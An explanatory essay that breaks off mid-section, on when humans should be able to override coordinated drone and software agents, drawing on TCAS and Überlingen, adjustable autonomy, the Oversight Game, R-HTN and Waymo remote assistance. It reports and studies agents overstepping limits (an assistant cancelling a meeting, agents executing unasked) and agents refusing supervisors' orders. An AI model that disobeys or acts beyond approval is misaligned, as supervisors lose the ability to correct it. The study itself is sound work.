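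Supporters of this view would bar overrides, or at least strongly discourage them, until a coordinated manoeuvre is complete. The planner has checked its joint plan, and the supervisor may have a good alternative, but overriding one agent can leave the team carrying out part of each plan. Nobody has checked that combination, and it may be unsafe even if both plans are sound. Drones that pass close to one another also have to rely on their teammates to finish their parts. If any drone might halt at any moment, all of them need wider margins, and a narrow canyon may not have room for that.

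The best evidence comes from aviation, where a collision-avoidance system coordinates two aircraft while a controller on the ground directs both.

### How TCAS pairs a climb with a descent

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an airliner that advises the pilots how to avoid another aircraft but does not move the controls. BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes how it works in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead, and the replies include altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and measures its direction with a special antenna. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.

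Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, if the two will pass too close in height, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The software avoids crossing the flight paths, so the aircraft that is slightly higher normally climbs. Each crew should react within about five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Once the danger has passed, both crews hear "clear of conflict" and return to the altitude the controller assigned.

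A rate of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height with 30 seconds left after the pilots react. Ignoring the time they need to build up vertical speed, the possible results are:

| First aircraft | Second aircraft | Height difference after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as TCAS advises | Descends, as TCAS advises | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends, as TCAS advises | 750 feet |
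| Descends, as the controller instructs | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends, as the controller instructs | Descends, as TCAS advises | 0 feet |

If one crew ignores the advisory and stays level, the aircraft gain only half the intended separation. If that crew does the opposite of the advisory, they gain none, because the second crew, responding correctly, moves in the same direction. The controller's plan in the third row would also have worked if the second aircraft had stayed at its altitude.

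### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The fourth row is close to what happened over the German town of Überlingen. A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles at 36,000 feet, in German airspace managed by controllers in Zurich.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic that night, from two desks with separate radio frequencies. A colleague had gone to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a fallback mode that removed the visual warning of conflicts, and the controller did not know this. The main telephone lines were off and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen airport about a late Airbus. In Karlsruhe, the controllers' own warning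 went off about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to call Zurich but could not get through.

To keep the aircraft properly apart, the Zurich controller had to instruct the Tupolev by 21:33:49. The instruction came a minute later. BFU reconstructed the rest from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
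|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent | Finishes the instruction |
| 34 | | Pilot has switched off the autopilot and is starting down | |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
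| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction, which the crew then acknowledges |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent; the pilot complies | |
| 19 | | | Reports traffic to the Tupolev's right at 36,000 feet; it is to the left and already lower |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb; the copilot points it out again | Still descending | |
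| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, assumed the problem was solved and turned to the Airbus. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before the collision, it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within normal tolerance. The next update came eight seconds before the collision. No display in Zurich showed TCAS advisories, so the controller could learn of one only from a pilot. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the controller's exchange with the Tupolev was occupying the frequency.

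The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued its advisories. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that those advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

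The Tupolev's crew had reasons to trust the controller. The instructor had ordered the descent about two seconds before the advisory sounded, and BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Neither pilot at the controls had practised advisories in a simulator or, according to the airline, received one in flight. They may not have known that the other aircraft would receive the opposite advice. Flight International reported that the Tupolev's manual, the Russian rules and the manufacturer's guidance all ranked a controller's instruction above an advisory. BFU found this ranking less clear, because the Tupolev's manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

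### The warning from Japan and the rule of 2003

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing towards the path of a DC-10 of the same airline near Yaizu. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an online study of the Überlingen accident, the controller confused the two flight numbers and told the 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then advised a climb, but the pilot kept descending. The DC-10 was also descending, as its own TCAS had advised. Just before the paths crossed, the 747's pilot dived to pass underneath. According to the Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), 88 passengers and 12 crew were injured, all on the 747.

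The Japanese controller made a plain mistake, while the Zurich controller's instruction would have worked on its own. Both instructions left two aircraft descending towards each other, so better judgement on the ground would not remove the danger. Japan's investigators recommended that crews always comply with an advisory, but they did not send their recommendations to ICAO until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

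An international procedure already barred controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported following an advisory. In Zurich the report came too late, and the controller missed it. The procedure relied on the controller, who could not see the manoeuvre. In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to make the pilots responsible instead, by requiring them to follow an advisory whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO's council adopted stronger procedures on 13 March 2003, effective 27 November. These gave the advisory priority over the controller's instruction and warned crews against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory. A year after the council's decision, BFU was still asking ICAO to make its rules uniform and unambiguous.

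Ranking the controller first would also have given everyone a single rule and prevented the collision at Überlingen. The BFU ranks TCAS first because a resolution advisory appears only when the other safeguards, including the controller, have failed or are acting too late. Even a controller who is right far more often than TCAS over a whole year may be the worse guide in those 35 seconds.

Not every crew followed the rule. On 10 June 2011, a small business jet was climbing out of Zurich towards an Airbus A319 descending in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reported that controllers in Geneva had the wrong altitude for the Airbus in their system, and that five controllers missed the discrepancy. Both crews immediately followed their TCAS advisories. Then the Geneva controller, believing there was no time to consult anyone, told the jet's pilots to descend. They had been following the climb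 advisory for 14 seconds, but they obeyed the controller, although the advisory stayed active for another 18 seconds. At the closest point, the aircraft were 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically.

More than seven years after the rule took effect, the crew in that cockpit still followed a spoken order instead. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in ACAS II Bulletin, still presented "follow the RA" (resolution advisory) as the main lesson of the Japanese case. A drone will follow such a rule if its software enforces it, so no crew has to be persuaded, but it will also do so when the rule is wrong.

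These cases don't show how often TCAS is wrong. They are known because crews went against an advisory and came to harm or nearly did. A crew that ignored a bad advisory and flew on safely would be much less likely to appear in an accident report.

### Conditions that make the rule safe

The case for obeying TCAS depends on features that many team missions lack, such as a short manoeuvre. The crew gives up the controller's guidance for about half a minute and typically moves 300 to 500 feet from the assigned altitude. A supervisor usually loses little by waiting that long, and in a team with neglect benevolence the delay even helps.

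The system has also been tested and revised over years of use. Early versions produced nuisance alerts at low altitude, which engineers reduced in 1993. Crews were then moving so far from their assigned heights that they disrupted other traffic, which led to another version. Pilots also sometimes misunderstood the advisory "adjust vertical speed" and went the wrong way, so a version published in 2008 replaced it with "level off". A rule of strict obedience would have been harder to defend for the first version than for the later ones.

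TCAS also has a narrow purpose, to prevent collisions, and every controller shares it. Its designers disabled some of its advisories in situations where following them could be dangerous. Below 1,450 feet, the version on the Tupolev does not advise a faster descent, and close to the ground it gives no climb or descend advisories at all. If TCAS conflicts with the separate ground-proximity warning system, the Tupolev's manual gives priority to the ground warning.

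Finally, the controller cannot see the coordination. BFU recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens, which would weaken this part of the argument. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, puts more emphasis than BFU did on preparing for the maintenance work that had deprived the controller of support. If the visual warning had been working, the controller would have known of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision and could have resolved it before TCAS became involved.

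Those who want supervisors to be able to stop any agent can reasonably argue that Überlingen shows the need to repair the supervisor's equipment. Repairs would make such conflicts rarer, but a few would still reach the last half-minute, when better screens help less. The Zurich controller needed almost eight seconds just to speak the first instruction. The BFU doubted that the controller could have found a safe new instruction in the time left, even after seeing that both aircraft were descending.

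### How far the rule carries over to a whole mission

A relay handover can meet these conditions. It might take 40 seconds, the team can rehearse it hundreds of times in simulation, and its only purpose is to maintain the link. The supervisor would see two drones moving but not the exchange of signals between them. There is a good case for making the drones finish the handover before they accept a new command.

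Unlike the handover, the search it serves may last an hour on a route that nobody has flown, and its plan may rest on a wrong map. If the map puts a canyon wall 20 metres from its true position, the drones can coordinate perfectly and still fly into rock. Coordination makes their actions consistent with one another but does not test the assumptions they share. The goal can also become wrong, for example if the hiker is already safe.

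Suppose that each minute there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something happens to make the plan wrong. That chance is about 0.06 per cent over 35 seconds and about 6 per cent over an hour, a hundred times as high. Barring overrides for an hour would therefore be far more dangerous than barring them for 35 seconds, even if interrupting the drones at a bad moment did the same harm in both cases.

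The reason for ranking TCAS above the controller also does not apply to a planner. TCAS issues an advisory when normal supervision has failed, whereas a planner starts coordinated actions all day while supervision is working well. A supervisor who objects to one of these actions may have information that the planner lacks. Experiments on replanning have tested how often people's changes help.

Designers can divide a team mission in a similar way, protecting short stretches, such as a handover or two drones passing in a narrow gap, and leaving points between them where every agent can stop safely. A supervisor who sees that the map is wrong would then wait seconds for the next stopping point. This works only if the protected stretches are short and the safe stopping points exist. If the planner could label any action a protected manoeuvre, one could follow directly on another and prevent the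 supervisor from intervening for the whole mission. TCAS avoids this because a fixed threshold triggers each advisory and the crew then returns to the altitude the controller assigned.

### The loss of the last check

Critics object that the rule removes human judgement just when a mistake would be fatal. TCAS relies on the altitudes that aircraft report, and an airliner carries only one TCAS unit, so its advice cannot be checked against a second. A false altitude could produce bad advice, much as a false sensor reading wrongly activated MCAS on the 737 MAX, and pilots who were required to comply could not correct the error.

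Defenders reply that the rule applies only for seconds and otherwise leaves the mission to the supervisor. Controllers still choose the routes and altitudes. Under ICAO's procedures at the time of the Überlingen collision, a controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft when it left its assigned path to follow an advisory, and became responsible again once the crew had reported returning to that path and the controller had acknowledged the report. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argues that in those seconds the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

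The reply is stronger for airliners than for drones. TCAS advises the crews of both aircraft. Under BFU's proposed rule, the controller on the ground no longer decides, but a crew can refuse the advice if following it would endanger their own aircraft. A drone has no crew on board, so a rule against interrupting its manoeuvre may leave nobody able to refuse.

A better substitute for that person is a command that changes the manoeuvre for every agent at once. TCAS has one, called a reversal, in which the aircraft told to climb must now descend and the other must climb. The version in use at Überlingen allowed a reversal only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, at least four remained, and the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS did not issue a reversal. Eurocontrol's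 simulations showed that a modification engineers had already developed would have triggered one, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The 2008 version allows reversals in more of these cases.

For the relay handover, a team-wide stop could send the relay back to its post while the spare backs away. The supervisor could then interrupt without cutting off the canyon team, provided the relay still had enough charge to return and both drones received the command. Designers would have to test this stop procedure as thoroughly as the handover. In the last few seconds of the manoeuvre there may be no safe way to stop, in which case finishing it would be safer.

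## The view that the agent should decide when to ask and when to refuse

A team-wide stop for the relay handover helps only if the supervisor notices the handover going wrong, and people who supervise many agents miss a great deal. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, cite experiments in which people controlling several drones often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted, partly because they were busy with other tasks, such as positioning a drone for a photograph.

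On this view, the agent should be the one to contact its supervisor. A drone can check its own battery, motors and planner continuously, whereas a person supervising 250 vehicles could give each one only about a quarter of a second per minute. The agent should therefore work alone while all goes well and ask for help when a person could improve the decision. In some versions, it should also refuse a command that would do harm. Researchers call it adjustable autonomy when an agent varies its own independence in this way during a task.

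### Asking, buying time and acting alone

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed the method in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) after simpler rules failed in their own office. Their research group used Electric Elves, a team of software assistants, one for each person, that rescheduled meetings and found speakers. Each assistant learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make and which to hand over. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for the user's answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then had the assistants decide alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant reached this limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its learned rule approved each delay.

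They solved this by planning a whole sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A leaves it to the agent, and D changes the team's plan to buy time. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides alone. Under ADH, the agent first tries to decide alone, postpones the joint activity if it cannot decide in time, and then asks the human.

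The value of a decision made at time t is its expected quality minus the cost of waiting until then, or EQ(t) − W(t). Expected quality reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do. The waiting cost is the harm to the rest of the team, which grows until a deadline and then stays constant. Because the agent cannot know when the human will answer, it averages over the possible response times:

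expected value = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt,

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t. Buying time has its own cost, but it lowers the cost of the waiting that follows.

Suppose the relay drone above the canyon gets inconsistent battery readings and has to decide whether to stay. In this invented case, the supervisor's decision is worth 10 and the drone's own decision 4. The supervisor has a 0.6 chance of answering in any two-minute period. Waiting costs 2 in total after two minutes, 8 after four, because the other drones are by then entering the canyon, and 20 from the sixth minute on. To keep the sums short, an answer at any point in a period bears the cost of the whole period. Asking for two minutes and then deciding alone yields

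0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (4 − 2) = 5.6.

The drone can also gain time by telling the other three to circle outside the canyon. If this adds a penalty of 1 and the next two minutes of waiting then add only 2, the total penalty after four minutes is 5 instead of 8.

| Strategy | What the drone does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decides alone at once | 4.0 |
| H | Asks and waits as long as it takes | 3.7 |
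| H(4)A | Asks, waits up to four minutes, then decides alone | 4.6 |
| H(2)A | Asks, waits up to two minutes, then decides alone | 5.6 |
| H(2)DH(2)A | Asks, holds the others outside after two minutes, waits up to two more, then decides alone | 5.8 |

Asking without a time limit is worse here than not asking at all. Holding the other drones to gain time is worthwhile only if the penalty for holding them is less than 1.6. In experiments, Scerri and colleagues found that agents tended to decide alone when the penalty for gaining time was very low or very high, and to hand over more decisions when it was in between.

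The new version of Electric Elves ran 24 hours a day for several months and made thousands of these choices, which the researchers judged consistently sensible. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or reserve certain decisions for themselves. The system also dealt with meetings, and a cancelled meeting is much easier to repair than a crashed drone.

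### A robot that learned when help was useful

To use the formula, an agent must estimate how well it would do alone and how much the human would add. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict both for a robot exploring unfamiliar ground. The robot can carry on or ask its supervisor, who may place a waypoint for it to follow.

The software takes in the robot's recent speed, changes of position, explored area and time since the last alert, along with maps of how hard the nearby ground is to cross. It uses these to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would benefit from help. The software learned to make the first prediction from periods when no human waypoint was guiding the robot, and the second from how much new ground the robot covered after past interventions. The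 predictions affect alerts only indirectly, by shaping what the network learns about the situation. A separate output estimates the long-run value of asking for help and of carrying on.

That output learned from the following rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a time step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, the supervisor intervenes and the area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) |
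| The robot asks, the supervisor intervenes and the area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes and it stays stuck | +1 |

A successful intervention earns a reward between 6 and 11. The reward is about 8.3 for one extra square metre and about 10.9 for five, so a very useful rescue earns only slightly more than a useful one. The reward also includes no penalty for the supervisor's time when the help works. One might expect the robot to ask too often as a result.

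Jiang and colleagues cut the records of 134 simulated missions into more than 99,000 training sequences of 100 time steps. The software learned only from these records, without trying out new behaviour. The training method lowers the estimated value of choices that the records barely cover, to keep the software from favouring them. A model built from an earlier study of 27 people supplied additional waypoints typical of novices and experts.

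The comparison system used fixed thresholds, raising an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In simulation, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned policy with novice-like help and 232 with expert-like help, compared with 190 and 199 under the fixed thresholds. Under a simpler rule, the robot asked for help whenever predicted progress was low and predicted benefit was high enough, and it explored 205 and 219 square metres. The two predictions alone therefore account for more than half of the improvement. To check that the help itself made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with it.

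They then tested the policy outdoors with 20 people and a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. Each person supervised three ten-minute sessions in random order while also checking objects that the robot had detected in its camera images.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
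| Alerts that led to a helpful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The team explored 14 per cent more with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds, and had fewer interruptions and a lower workload. Trust did not differ significantly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed alerts intuitive because they coincided with visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the images, which is also when a supervisor is least likely to notice a problem unaided.

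This is good evidence that a robot can choose better moments to ask than a simple alarm does. However, most participants were novices, and each supervised only one robot. The study leaves to future work how several robots should compete for one person's attention. Its reward is also a limitation for team missions, because the policy learned to ask when exploration stalls. A drone that takes a risk for its teammates may be making excellent progress, and nothing in this reward would lead it to ask.

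### The Oversight Game

A help request is also useless if the supervisor approves it without checking it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both the agent's and the human's choices, extending the off-switch game from one decision to a long series. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer decides whether to act on it or ask the human. At the same time, the human decides whether to trust the agent or check.

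| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Their main result is that, under two conditions, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in one situation, the switch cannot harm the human.

First, the game must be a Markov potential game. Such a game has a single function, Φ, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Each player's value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's behaviour. Second, the human must not benefit merely from being asked, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. Formally, the human's remainder must not fall when the agent stops asking.

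In the proof, the human's behaviour stays the same, so the agent's remainder does too. Any gain the agent makes by acting must then come from a rise in Φ. The human's value is Φ plus a remainder that has not fallen, so the human's value cannot have fallen either.

Designers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human exactly the same reward, but this makes the result almost trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. If each player's reward may differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of the paper's experiments. Even a slight difference in goals therefore makes the guarantee too weak to rely on over a long mission.

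The assumption that questions burden the supervisor may not hold for real supervisors either. Jiang and colleagues note that requests that come too rarely can weaken a person's situation awareness. Even a question with an obvious answer may help a supervisor by drawing attention to a drone that will need a difficult decision later.

In the first experiment, an agent had learned to cross a simulated grid before the researchers added lava to its usual route. A second program played the human, who could recognise immediate danger but did not know the way, and corrected the agent with random safe moves. The two learned to reach the goal without touching lava, and the agent asked on about 28 per cent of steps. In the second experiment, language models played both the agent and the human in 144 office and household scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask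 in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The researchers had specified in advance which situations were risky and penalised mistakes in them. Two programs can evidently learn to avoid known dangers together, but the experiments did not test whether people would check when asked.

In the game, the human also cannot override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily. Anyone who thinks a supervisor must be able to stop any agent would say the game lacks the most important safeguard.

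### Three answers for software agents

Many software agents follow blunt rules about when to ask. A rule that requires approval for every file change interrupts the user for a temporary note as well as for the deletion of a home directory, and users learn to approve requests without reading them. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a small separate model that reviews each proposed action and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. It refuses actions that would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted, and asks when an action is not harmful in itself but the user's intention or the target is unclear.

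The model assigns a probability to each answer. If refusal is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it compares only the other two, using

q = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)],

and executes the action if q reaches a threshold. With probabilities of 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, q is 0.625. The model would execute the action at a threshold of 0.5 and ask at 0.68. An operator can therefore make the same model more cautious without retraining it. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a customer-support system.

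Chen and colleagues measured how often each model asked about an action it should have executed, and how often it executed an action it should have asked about. They also excluded one service, email, from training.

| Model | Needless questions | Missed questions | Needless questions, email | Missed questions, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
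| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 7.7% |

The two general models, which newer ones have since replaced, received only written instructions, whereas Safety Sentry had trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme. Some of its advantage therefore comes from knowing the scheme's conventions. Even so, the results suggest that an agent needs more than general ability to know when a particular user wants to be asked. When the researchers removed from the training data all examples containing a user's preferences, accuracy on cases with such preferences fell from 87.5 to 74.3 per cent. A drone supervisor's preferences probably matter in the same way, and they may change during a mission.

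### Refusing a command

Safety Sentry refuses actions that another program proposes. Refusing a supervisor's order is more serious. Mirsky (2025) defends such refusals in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* with the example of a guide dog trained to disobey an order to step into the road when a car is coming.

Mirsky sets out five steps, which she developed with Peter Stone, for an agent to go through before it disobeys. In the canyon, with the other three drones between the rock walls, they might apply to an order recalling the relay as follows:

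1. The agent keeps its global objectives in view, such as preserving the drones and their link to the supervisor.
2. It identifies the local objective behind the order, which is to get a drone with a low battery home.
3. It infers the supervisor's plan, perhaps an immediate flight home by someone who has not noticed where the other drones are.
4. It checks whether that plan is consistent with the objectives and finds that the recall would cut the link.
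5. It mediates by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the order. It could suggest sending the spare drone first.

An agent that only checks whether the next action is safe might miss the conflict, since flying home is safe for the relay. Mirsky gives a similar example of a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a crossing its user cannot manage.

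The guide dog is a weaker precedent for the relay than it seems. When the dog refuses to go, it and its owner stay on the pavement, and the owner can think again. When a drone refuses a recall, it keeps flying and using its battery. Refusing to stop may therefore leave less time to correct a mistake than refusing to start. Mirsky limits the proposal to agents that fully share their human teammates' goals and have clearly defined boundaries, and she wants human designers to keep ultimate control. In her example of a surgical robot, the designers control the thresholds at which it acts by itself, which does not guarantee that the surgeon in the room can overrule it. She also warns that attackers might use an agent's ability to disobey to switch off its safeguards.

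Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built R-HTN, a planner that lets an agent refuse a user's orders. It uses hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches single actions. Each agent has directives, such as never entering a red zone. Before each action, the planner checks whether the agent's current state violates a directive, then whether the action would lead to a state that does. If there is a violation, a nonadaptive agent stops, and an adaptive agent looks for another way to do the task. A compliant agent ignores the directives and follows the user's orders.

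The researchers sent five simulated drones across a grid of 20 by 20 cells with ten red zones that could move. Each drone had 38 energy points and spent one on an ordinary step and 20 on any step into, out of or within a red zone. The adaptive drones reached an average of 4 to 4.5 of their five destinations, compared with 2 to 3 for the compliant drones and 2 to 2.5 for the nonadaptive ones. Adaptive and nonadaptive drones never entered a red zone, whereas the compliant drones broke the directive four to six times per run. The adaptive drones, which disobeyed the letter of an order, therefore served its purpose better than the drones that obeyed or stopped.

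The map made this relatively easy, because there was always a gap between red zones. When several directives conflict, the planner chooses one arbitrarily. The paper leaves for later research the case of a drone that has to cross a red zone to avoid a crash, but locally unsafe actions like this cause supervisors the most trouble. A relay drone with a directive to fly home at 10 per cent battery would refuse an order to stay above the canyon, even if staying were right for the mission.

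### How driverless cars ask for help

Driverless taxis put part of this view into practice. When a car cannot proceed or is unsure how to, it can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer questions and offer advice but do not drive the cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

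Such a ratio works only if the cars seldom need help at the same time. All seven companies questioned by US Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US transport safety board, describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

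The car had stopped correctly and asked a sensible question, but the assistant's answer made a safe situation dangerous. All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. More generally, an agent asks because it is uncertain, and the same uncertainty gives it little basis for rejecting the answer.

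It can still decide how much evidence it needs before moving. Suppose a car puts the chance of active signals at 70 per cent, and assistants answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. After one "No", the chance is still

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.11.

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1 per cent. A second, independent "No" would reduce that chance to 0.6 per cent. These invented figures show why a car may need more than one answer before it passes a bus, even if one is enough to keep it stopped.

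The safety board is still investigating. It is also looking into an incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after its cars had passed school buses in the city.

An agent that asks too many questions can do as much harm as one that gives a wrong answer. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. If each answer takes 30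 seconds, 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to respond to 1,000 cars asking at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, and according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, assistants may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent. A drone team has the same weakness. Fog or a lost satellite signal could make every drone ask for help when the supervisor is busiest, and the order of the supervisor's answers would matter because the drones depend on one another. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which in the notation of Electric Elves moved those decisions from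 H (the human) to A (the agent).

### When the agent does not know that it is wrong

Critics object that an agent mistaken about the mission may also be mistaken about when to ask. If the relay drone overestimates its battery charge, it detects no problem and sends no request. The supervisor may take its silence to mean that all is well.

Agents sometimes act when they should ask. In Electric Elves, one assistant generalised from too few examples and volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3 asked very few needless questions but went ahead without asking in 58 per cent of the cases that called for a question. Safety Sentry's rate was 5 per cent, but even at that rate, the chance of missing at least one question over 20 such cases is about 64 per cent if the errors are independent.

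The objection is weaker if the agent's request for help is based on different information from its plan. The help policy of Jiang and colleagues tracks how much ground the robot actually covers, so it can detect that the robot is stuck even while the route planner still predicts that it will get through. Safety Sentry is separate from the agent whose actions it reviews. Teammates can also provide a check, since the drones in the canyon could report a weakening signal even if the relay detects no fault.

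But a separate trigger helps only with errors whose cause does not also affect the trigger. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes, and tests show that its trigger catches 80 per cent of mistakes, so one would expect it to miss two. If five of the mistakes come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the trigger, the trigger misses all five and one of the other five, for a total of six. A test without sensor faults would not reveal this, so developers need to introduce such faults and count how often the trigger misses the resulting mistakes.

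For the same reason, letting an agent refuse is riskier than letting it ask. A supervisor who notices the relay losing height can still recall a drone that failed to ask for help, but not one that also rejects the recall because it relies on its own battery estimate. Designers can let an agent ask without letting it refuse. On receiving a recall, the relay could reply that three drones depend on its signal and propose sending the spare, then obey if the supervisor repeats the order. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues want to add a similar safeguard to R-HTN, so that agents explain why they are disobeying and users can overrule them. The exchange would take a few seconds and give a supervisor who had forgotten about the drones in the canyon a chance to reconsider.

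## The view that limits should be set before the mission

Even if the relay drone requests a decision at the right time, the supervisor has only seconds to decide whether the search justifies risking a drone. On this view, people should make that judgement during planning. The search commander, the drones' owner and the supervisor agree which risks the agents may take and what gains would justify them. They then set operating limits, within which the agents may act without approval. Software enforces these limits during the mission, and the supervisor intervenes only at points named in the plan.

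Planners have time that a supervisor lacks. They can check how long the drones actually fly on a low battery, debate what a lost drone is worth, rehearse the plan in simulation and sign it. Airline crews already work this way when they calculate V1 before the takeoff run, so nobody has to estimate a stopping distance at 140 knots. Software can also apply the same limit to 250 vehicles at once, whether the supervisor on duty is nervous or careless.

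For the canyon search, the limits might look like this, with invented figures:

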